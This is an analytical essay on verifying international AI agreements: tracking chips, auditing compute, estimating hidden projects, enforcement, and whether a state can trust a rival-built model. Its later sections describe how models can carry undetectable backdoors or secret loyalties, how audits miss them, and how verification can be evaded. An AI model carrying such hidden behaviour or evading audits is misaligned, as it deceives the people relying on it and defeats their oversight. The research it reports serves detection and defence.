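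Inspectors could start by establishing how the provider had used all its chips since the agreement began. A full account would rule out a large undeclared training run during that period. But the provider could have stored a model it finished earlier offline, and no record of chip use would reveal it until the provider ran many copies. Better training methods could also produce a stronger model from the same compute.

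Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test a rival's declared models without learning its secrets. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that can run only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. Inspectors could run their tests in this mode and confirm that the tested model has the same code and weights as the one in daily use. However, existing chips may not withstand tampering by a state, and the method cannot find models the provider has not declared.

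Under an asymmetric restriction, nobody checks for secretly built AI, because the provider openly keeps a better system than the one it shares. The provider doesn't have to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories and military data centres, which makes the deal much easier to sign. But the recipient cannot tell whether it is one generation behind or three, or whether the gap is growing. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard keeps to the pact because it could resume the race from as good a position as before, so it needs to know the size of the gap.

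The provider could offer a partial check by letting inspectors confirm how much compute it uses for training, without seeing the models. The recipient would then notice if the provider sped up by using more chips, but would miss an acceleration like Anthropic's.

Even good evidence may not end suspicion. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds that Americans still worry about a secret Chinese advantage that tests miss, and considers this problem more psychological than technical. A recipient state that had given up its own frontier programme would have less evidence than Washington has now and more reason to worry.

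### Counting the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods of checking compliance by how much access they require. Satellites can be used without the permission of the state being checked, inspectors can visit only if that state invites them, and devices inside data centres require the most cooperation.

New chips are the easiest to track because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip and check that it reached a registered data centre.

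Each state would declare the chips it already has in use. Inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records, visit the data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to show that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

A method for locating chips remotely is still in development. Servers in known places would send a chip coded messages and time its replies. A signal travels at most about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be no more than about 300 kilometres from the server. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply but not speed it up. But anyone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies could make another machine answer in its place.

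Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Hidden buildings may be hard to find, and better distributed training will let many small sites work together as one large one.

American export controls show how easily governments lose track of chips. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Chinese buyers can redirect chips after import, and shell companies can hide who uses them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates with 90 per cent confidence that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

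The Chinese government could help inspectors find most of these chips if it wanted an agreement to work, but if it meant to cheat, it would start with a large stock of chips whose paperwork was already false.

Inspectors would also need access to other countries, because Chinese companies use data centres abroad. Epoch estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025 (cited in Fernholz, *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*).

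Satellite images can help check some of the declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one independent source of evidence among several. The images show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips inside are computing. Electricity records also help, because a cluster of 30,000 chips would use roughly 40 megawatts. That much demand would be hard to hide in a village, though a state could easily hide it beside an aluminium smelter.

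A newer method finds evidence in the weights. Training begins with numbers that a chip generates by formula, in an arrangement that depends on the type of chip. Traces of that arrangement can survive training. In November 2026 the researcher Will DePue searched about six trillion combinations of starting numbers and chip configurations for matches with published models. According to Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*, he found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from sale to China, in six models from four Chinese companies. The method also correctly identified the hardware of all 24 models whose developers had already named it.

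The traces do not prove smuggling, because the companies could have used Blackwell chips in another country. The method also requires the model's weights, which a state with a secret model would not publish. A developer that knew about the method could evade it by generating the starting numbers on a different chip.

### Working out what the chips are doing

A data centre that serves millions of users and one that trains a forbidden model may look the same from outside. Inspectors could ask the operator to account for every hour of chip time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 7 million of them, 200,000 remain unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those hours could supply:

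200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP

That is too little for a frontier model, but four such months would supply more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained hours over time and across sites.

Inspectors could check the declared work by rerunning randomly chosen parts of it. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, 100 random checks would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Scher and Thiergart point out that both states would have to trust the computers used to rerun the work, because those computers would handle the operator's secrets. Building a data centre that both states trust would be difficult.

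Measuring electricity use from outside would reveal less, but a state determined to cheat could probably disguise training as ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of, say, 128 could exchange data freely with each other but have only a slow link to anything outside the group.

Answers to users are short text, so they fit through a slow link, but training across many groups requires them to exchange corrections to the weights. For a trillion-weight model, one full set of corrections is about two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit a second. Ten thousand exchanges would take five years. But developers are finding ways to exchange corrections less often, so limiting link speed would become less effective.

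The most ambitious tool is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, called a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. It could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it connects to. Its casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

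The verification technology is still not ready. In 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, urged the US government to speed up the development of verification tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is optimistic that states could check AI development in data centres within a few years, but only if they made a serious effort to build and install special hardware. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* allows one to two years for the devices that Plan A needs.

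These estimates leave little time, because Kokotajlo's median forecast, according to Rodriguez and Cox, is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. An agreement signed before the devices are ready would have to rely on frequent visits by inspectors, who would see more of the rival states' secrets.

Inspectors could interview engineers and offer whistleblowers protection and rewards. Neither method needs new technology, and people may notice what devices miss. Suppose 500 people know about a hidden project and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it each year. The chance that it stays secret for one year is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Over ten years, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

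This treats each person's decision to speak out as independent, but fear of the same security service may keep them all silent. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden from the early 1970s until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Western governments suspected it before then but had little proof.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI trusted by both states could examine secret work and report only whether the work broke the rules. This would depend on technology that does not yet exist.

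### Two schemes compared

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and the AI Futures Project's Plan A would both track chips closely but allow very different amounts of AI development.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | None above 10²⁴ FLOP; between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring | A shared ceiling on capabilities that rises over time |
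| Limit on chips | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites | All known chips in sites that the other country can audit |
| AI research | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or makes checking harder | Publication of frontier research, with limits on new algorithms |
| Expected gaps | Search by intelligence agencies, police and inspectors; no single estimate | About 1.5 per cent of existing chips remain hidden |

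Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP but about five years to perform 10²⁴. A university could therefore keep a small cluster without much risk to the agreement. The upper limit is lower than the compute used to train some well-known older models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

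A low limit on cluster size gives inspectors time, because a cheating state would break the rules long before it had anything very dangerous. But 1,875 permitted clusters of 16 chips would contain 30,000 chips. If a state could secretly link them over the internet, it could train a much larger model without any single site being illegal, although slow connections would waste some of the computing power.

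Plan A would leave many more chips running and produce more benefits. Its inspectors would have to judge how capable models are as well as how much compute they used, and rivals are more likely to dispute judgments about capability.

### How far a hidden project could get

Suppose a state owns two million high-end chips, roughly what Epoch's smuggling estimate implies for China in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it hid 1.5 per cent, it would have 30,000. Together they could perform:

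30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The table shows how long training would take with these chips, with the draft treaty's 16, and with the number Epoch thinks smugglers brought to China.

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | 4,950 years |
| 30,000 | 23 hours | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 4.4 days | 44 days |

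A state with 30,000 hidden chips would exceed the draft treaty's upper limit on training compute within a day. In about three months, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would exceed that size by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The hidden model would therefore be large by recent standards, but it would soon be far from the largest.

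DeepSeek's experience also suggests that 30,000 chips are too few to compete at the frontier. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Huawei's chips differ from Nvidia's, so the comparison is approximate.

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project nevertheless estimates a hidden project would need "north of a decade" to reach superintelligence and a decisive advantage. Getting there would require years of experiments and new ideas as well as one training run. Plan A assumes the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them doing AI research, so it would have around a two-hundredth of the research compute. It could copy new methods but not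 new chips, so the plan's limits on new algorithms would slow it further.

### Is ten years realistic?

The formula for research speed used earlier helps to test the estimate. Plan A's forecast of two months from expert-beating AI to superintelligence is for a programme running at full speed. Suppose a hidden project already has such an AI and 1.5 per cent of the usual chips. If nearly all its researchers are AIs running on those same chips, its labour and its compute for experiments both fall to 1.5 per cent:

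speed = √(0.015 × 0.015) = 0.015

time = 2 months ÷ 0.015 ≈ 11 years

This is close to the AI Futures Project's answer, although its own model is more detailed. Now suppose the project has as much labour as a full-sized programme, because it can send its programming and analysis to a shared AI on someone else's chips:

speed = √(1 × 0.015) ≈ 0.12

time = 2 months ÷ 0.12 ≈ 16 months

The ten-year estimate therefore depends heavily on keeping the shared AI from helping with hidden research.

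The share of hidden chips could also be larger than 1.5 per cent. Epoch's median estimate implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 per cent would be 330,000. Its low and high estimates for smuggling differ by 1.3 million, about four times as many. Governments would have better records than Epoch, but they would have to remove most of this uncertainty to be confident of finding 98.5 per cent of the chips.

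It also matters whose chips the percentage refers to. *Introducing Plan A* applies it both to all existing chips and to China's own. If China hid 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, it would be hiding about a sixth of its own.

A breakthrough in algorithms would be harder to guard against. In the published discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argues that researchers will probably find a learning method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Another replies that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, which would leave small projects behind. Nobody can yet settle this disagreement. If the first reader is right, Plan A's rule that companies publish their research would help a hidden project.

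A state could also steal the weights of a strong model from a monitored site instead of training its own. *Introducing Plan A* proposes making the connections out of data centres so slow that copying the weights would take decades, and having guards search visitors for drives. These measures would have to work against the state where the data centre is located.

Other difficulties would slow the cheating state. Its chips would wear out, and it could not easily replace them if inspectors were watching the chip factories. It would also need factories, robots or weapons to turn a powerful AI into military power, and satellites could see many of these. But a state could do great damage with much less than superintelligence, for instance with a model that is very good at hacking.

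Ten years is a reasonable estimate for a small hidden project that starts well before AI can automate its own research and gets no help from the shared system. It is too optimistic an estimate of how long an agreement could prevent any dangerous secret model.

### What follows detection

Inspectors will rarely catch a forbidden training run in progress. They are more likely to find indirect evidence, such as missing chips, an unexplained power line or an engineer's account of secret work. The accused state would offer an innocent explanation, and the accuser might not want to reveal how its spies got their information.

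If the provider hosts the shared model, it can respond to cheating by suspending the recipient's access. The draft treaty lists export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would let its members disrupt the development of superintelligence if these failed. Disruption could include cyber sabotage or an attack on a data centre. But attackers must know where the chips are, and a state could spread hidden chips over many sites. A recipient has fewer options when the provider cheats, since it has no access to withdraw and may have stopped its own research.

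Plan A tries to give both sides the same power to punish each other. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them. Chinese data centres would be in Canada. American chips would also need regular coded messages from China to keep running, so China could stop them without an attack.

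The arrangement is meant to prevent an open breakout from the monitored sites. Plan A allows a huge supply of chips while restricting the AI that runs on them. If a state seized ten million of those chips and abandoned the agreement, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under three days. Forethought compares the chips to dry tinder because they could make a renewed race much faster than one that had never stopped. It considers this a minor drawback if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in disaster. But if limited compute would otherwise have kept AI progress gradual, the stockpile could greatly increase the danger.

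*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that Mongolia and Canada are sovereign countries with their own interests, and that making each side vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable. Once hospitals, banks and factories depend on the chips, a government will also hesitate to shut the chips down because a few thousand are missing, and its rival may expect this. Threatening a smaller penalty, such as a temporary limit on chip deliveries, would be more believable for smaller violations.

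### How an agreement could end

An agreement can end even if nobody cheats. *Introducing Plan A* treats arms control as its closest precedent. The treaties limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, amid the war in Ukraine. That treaty expired in 2026. A new government may also reject its predecessor's deal, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal.

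Any agreement based on compute would gradually weaken as training came to need less of it. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every year, as assumed earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 10²³ FLOP in ten years. The 16 unmonitored chips that the draft treaty permits could then train it in about six months, and better chips would shorten that time. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research into algorithms, but that research is much harder to monitor than a data centre because some of it needs only a notebook or a small computer.

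Plan A assumes that its agreement will eventually end and aims to make advanced AI safe before then. Timewell, a Japanese website, reports that the plan's supporters give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and consider an unrestrained race the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 per cent. Their estimates have varied. Rodriguez and Cox gave 5 to 20 per cent for something like Plan A, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since publication.

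The 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, which *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* attributes to the plan's supporters, is equivalent to a risk of about 6 per cent a year. If it applies to an agreement that states have already reached, the chance that they reach one and it stays intact for ten years is:

between 0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 2 per cent and 0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 8 per cent

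## Whether a state can trust a system its rival helped to build

Even a state that is certain its rival has no secret project might hesitate to run its ministries on software the rival trained. The system might contain a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only on a secret signal, or it might be built to covertly favour the country that made it. A provider that also hosts the system can read the recipient's queries, secretly return worse answers, and switch the service off.

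The provider, by contrast, fears that the recipient might steal the weights, restore the removed abilities, or use distillation to build its own model.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The most discouraging result on backdoors is a mathematical proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. They proved that the company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

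Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature check into the model. If the last digits of an application form a valid signature, the model reverses its answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank could test the model for years without setting off the backdoor, because setting it off would require forging a signature. But someone who examined the model's weights, rather than only testing it, might notice the check.

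The second method defeats that examination too. The company trains the model exactly as the bank asked, on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The bank could tell this model from an honestly trained one only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, not the large language models that states would share. Still, it means nobody can promise a general method for finding backdoors by inspecting weights.

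*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for the narrower case of an attacker who plants a backdoor only by adding doctored examples to the training data. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this prediction.

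The result does little to reassure a recipient state. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, but a provider saving those inputs for a war would never have used them, so the defender would have none. Kaneko's proof also does not cover the random numbers or the weights, both of which the provider controls.

### What audits find

Researchers test audits by planting hidden behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model, to favour a particular politician for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). When a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did so in about 70 per cent of the intended conversations, but in no more than 2.5 per cent of conversations that only looked similar.

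The auditors could question the models but not examine their weights. Five techniques found nothing when the auditors knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, and still found nothing when the auditors knew which circumstances brought out the behaviour. Once the auditors knew the name of the politician a model was loyal to, the techniques succeeded in 0 to 17 per cent of attempts. This last result is the most relevant to rival states, because a Chinese auditor of an American model would start by suspecting that it favours the United States.

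A larger test gave better results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models to conceal it. An AI auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations, or 58 per cent with the best tool, which used a second AI to write many opening passages for the model to continue.

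Tools for examining the models' internal workings helped less than one might expect, and one of them cut the auditor's success rate to 22.3 per cent. The way the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered more. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded over 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned it from examples. A hostile state would train on examples because the behaviour is then harder to detect. A stronger auditor might do better, since the one tested was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026.

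Comparing weights looks more promising. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged all 50 backdoored models in one test and, after a correction, none of the six clean ones. But with only six clean models, a method that wrongly flags 39 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing them all (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The method also needs clean models for comparison, and a state would have none if its rival supplied the only model of its kind.

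A recipient could instead watch for suspicious requests while the system is running. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a detector rated an input that set off a backdoor as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 99 per cent of the time. False alarms could still overwhelm the people checking them. If a country sent 10 million requests a day and the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent, its staff would have to investigate 100,000 false alarms a day.

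Audits can therefore catch careless sabotage but cannot certify that a model has none. A cautious recipient would keep the shared system away from weapons and power grids, and check its important advice against a domestic model's. Both precautions reduce what the recipient gains from the bargain.

### Spying and poorer answers

A company that hosts a model can see which governments are using it and for what. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified users linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. In Mali, a consultant to the security authorities had used Claude to build a system that compiled dossiers from mobile-phone data. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company stopped the operations it found and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. This may be good policy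 towards people who spy on dissidents, but it also shows a rival government how much its own officials would reveal by using a hosted model.

The provider needs to monitor the recipient's requests to enforce restrictions on a hosted model. A provider that promised never to read those requests would have trouble noticing when someone extracted a withheld ability. When Anthropic released Fable, it kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards.

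In July 2026 a Chinese government platform treated one such precaution as evidence of spying. The National Vulnerability Database warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. The warning covered versions of the tool released between April and June, not Anthropic's models in general. It advised users to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the code. Alibaba had already told its employees that it would ban the tool.

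Huang reports in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code* that the allegation began with a Reddit post. An Anthropic engineer replied that the code was an experiment to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, and that the company was removing it. The recipient saw surveillance in code that the provider had meant to protect its model from copying. This kind of backdoor was easier to find because it was in ordinary software.

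It would be harder to prove that a provider was secretly giving one country worse answers. If the provider lowered that country's share of correct answers from 80 to 78 per cent, the country would need to ask about 6,500 test questions through its own account, and as many through an account the provider could not link to it, to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing. If the provider weakened only its answers on submarine design, a general test could miss the change altogether.

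### Dependence and cut-off

According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), countries that cannot build frontier models alone can either rely on American or Chinese systems, or limit their use of AI and fall behind. If they rely on a foreign system, its supplier could copy their data, worsen or withdraw the service, build its own values into the model, or demand worse terms of trade. The blueprint, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends that these countries pool their chips, researchers and data to build their own model. It describes open-weight models as only a partial answer, because licences limit their use and governments may stop companies from releasing the best ones.

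The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed how quickly access can be cut off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday without details of the security concern. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans lost access too, because the company could not single out foreign users at short notice. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the legal basis novel because the government treated giving someone access to a model as an export.

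Fable returned after about two and a half weeks. By then the French research minister had warned of a "kill switch" that threatened scientific work, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). France is an American ally, and a rival would expect worse treatment. MacCarthy thinks the episode will make it hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models.

The terms of Fable's return may also worry a foreign government. Anthropic agreed to coordinate its releases with Washington and report malicious activity to it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only that the safeguards were strong enough, but a government looking for hidden loyalties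 could take the word as a sign of one.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without holding its weights. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later also accused Alibaba.

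Anthropic also cites evidence from China. An article in a state-owned outlet described distillation as a "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher said laboratories use it to avoid building their own training data supply. The White House has issued a memo on the practice, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. But the accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and although records of suspicious accounts show what someone collected, they don't show how much it improved a particular model.

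The figures suggest that distillation supplements ordinary training rather than replacing it. If each exchange contained 1,000 fragments of text, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion fragments, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion used to train the illustrative model described earlier. The exchanges are useful in the later stages of training, where good examples of reasoning and completed tasks are scarce, but the developer still needs plenty of chips.

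An agreement would make distillation harder to notice. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a normal number for a busy programmer. If 100 million people in a recipient country each sent ten requests a day, the accounts' 16 million exchanges would be 1.6 per cent of one day's traffic. The provider would have to look for copying in the recipient's data centres rather than in its requests.

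Filters on the shared model offer some protection, because a copy trained on its answers cannot learn about nerve agents if those answers never mention them. But the copy can still learn to program and reason, which would help the recipient with the AI research it had promised to give up.

### Who holds the weights

Having the weights would relieve several of the recipient's fears, because the recipient could keep the system running after a quarrel, ask it questions in private and search it for backdoors with every available method. But the recipient could also do what the provider fears, which is to retrain the system to restore withheld abilities and use it as a starting point for something stronger. If the provider hosts the system instead, it keeps control, and the recipient has to trust the provider for as long as it uses the system.

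Most of the remedies below shift this risk from one state to the other. Watching the training comes closest to avoiding this, because it can reassure a recipient that never receives the weights.

### Watching the training together

If auditors cannot find a backdoor in a finished model, the two states could try to stop anyone from planting one. They would agree on the training code and data, then observe the whole training run. They would also have to generate the random numbers used in training together, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by controlling only those numbers. Each state could choose a number and give the other a sealed copy, so that neither could change its number after seeing the other's. They would then open the copies and combine the two numbers. The result is random as long as at least one state chose its number at random.

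Checking the data is harder. Lamerton and Roger had an AI rate samples of training conversations, and it picked out doctored ones even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than when they were common. They also cite research in which about 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. The states would have to scan everything, because if the illustrative model's training text consisted of 20 billion documents, a random sample of a million would have only a 1.2 per cent chance of including any of the 250.

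Joint observation addresses the fear of backdoors and hidden loyalties, but it exposes the provider's data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. It works best when the provider supplies only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to check a trainer whose expertise the customer also needs, and a leading AI state would be such a trainer.

The observers' equipment could contain a backdoor, a risk that Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) raise in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Their account of the Open Skies Treaty suggests a solution. That treaty let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply one of its own. A state could likewise supply the computers used to check its training run, if the visiting observers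 could examine them.

### Two versions of one base model

Goldstein and Salib propose two national versions of the system. Each state would run its own, and neither could switch off the other's, which would ease fears that the system would have foreign values or that a rival could cut off access.

National versions would protect less against backdoors, because a backdoor in the base model would pass into both versions. Further training might not remove it; Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive such training. Each state could also try to restore the capabilities the laboratory left out, so national versions suit restrictions aimed at terrorists better than restrictions the states aim at each other.

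### Where the computers stand

The provider could install the system in the recipient's country and keep the weights encrypted. The recipient could then prevent the provider from reading its requests or shutting the system down. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the recipient, with the machines in its own building, would have years to try to extract them.

Hosting the system in a neutral country makes it harder to steal or cut off, although the host could seize the machines or read the data passing through them. China's Ministry of State Security already worries about intermediaries, and in June 2026 it warned of data leaks through relay services that connect Chinese users to foreign models, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026).

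Moving the computers would not free the system from the provider's laws either. The June order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, so Anthropic would have had to obey it even if the chips had been in Geneva. A neutral host would need the legal right and its own engineers to keep the service running against the provider's wishes.

### A key that takes two of three

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and requiring two thirds of the project's founders to agree before anyone can unlock them. In a three-country version, the United States might provide a system to China, with Switzerland as the neutral party, and any two of the three could unlock the weights.

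The secret key is a number S. The system picks another random number, a, and gives party number x the share:

share = S + a × x

This example keeps the numbers small by counting on a clock with hours from 0 to 10, so 11 becomes 0. If S is 7 and a is 3, the United States (x = 1) gets 10, China (x = 2) gets 2 and Switzerland (x = 3) gets 5. The United States and China can find a by subtracting the American share from the Chinese one: 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 on this clock. They then recover the key as 10 − 3 = 7. The United States learns nothing about the key from its share alone, because every possible key would give it the same share for some value of a. It would have to guess the key, and real keys are far too long for that.

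If China breaks the agreement, it cannot unlock the weights with its share of the key alone, while the United States and Switzerland can keep using the model without that share. If the United States breaks the agreement, China and Switzerland can unlock the weights together, provided that they have an encrypted copy and enough chips to run the model. But the United States trained the model and may have kept an unencrypted copy. Splitting the key therefore restrains the recipient more than the provider, unless both states observed the training and made sure that no unencrypted copy left the building.

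Any two of the three parties can overrule a veto by the third. Washington could not cut off such a system by itself, a protection the recipient wants. But China also could not stop a use of the system that it considered dangerous if the other two approved.

If two parties collude, they can secretly unlock, copy and retrain the weights. The third may never find out, and changing the key afterwards would not recover the copies. Because the rivals would seldom agree, Switzerland would in practice decide who controls the system. Both rivals would therefore have strong reasons to bribe, threaten or hack Switzerland.

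| Shares needed | One party alone | Two parties together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Can unlock the weights | Can unlock the weights |
| 2 of 3 | Can neither unlock nor block | Can unlock the weights and exclude the third |
| 3 of 3 | Can block everyone | Can block but not unlock |

Splitting the key can even make theft easier for a member. Suppose a thief has a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing any given share. An outsider needs two shares, which has a probability of about 0.12 per cent. China already has one and needs either of the others:

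1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 per cent

That is twice what the risk of theft would have been if the United States had guarded the whole key alone. Requiring all three shares would cut the risk to 0.04 per cent, but any party could then shut everyone out by withholding its share.

Under Forethought's proposal, unlocking the model weights would take the votes of six of the nine founding members, so the United States could not unlock them alone and any four founders could block it. A rival that accepted access without joining would have no say in the decision.

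### Switches and double consent

A kill switch lets a state stop the system without anyone's permission. Forethought would give one to the leaders of every founding country, mainly to prevent the United States from seizing the data centres after building AGI. The switches would make such a seizure less useful, but also make the service less reliable. If each of nine countries had an independent 2 per cent chance a year of using its switch by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent.

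Double consent would require both states to enter a code before a large training run or another sensitive task could begin. It would be an international version of the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons. This would reassure each state that the other could not upgrade the system alone, but it would also let either hold up an improvement that the other badly needed.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because keeping a warhead locked in peacetime harms nobody, while cutting off a shared AI could disrupt hospitals that may depend on it every hour. The states could therefore set different rules for new training and existing service. New training would need both states' codes, and either state could halt it at once. A state that wanted to end the existing service would have to give, say, 90 days' notice, so that the recipient had time to switch to another system. A dangerous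 model might keep running during those 90 days, so the parties would also need an emergency procedure.

If both states can shut down the shared system but the provider keeps a better model for itself, the provider has more power, because only it could shut the system down and carry on as before.
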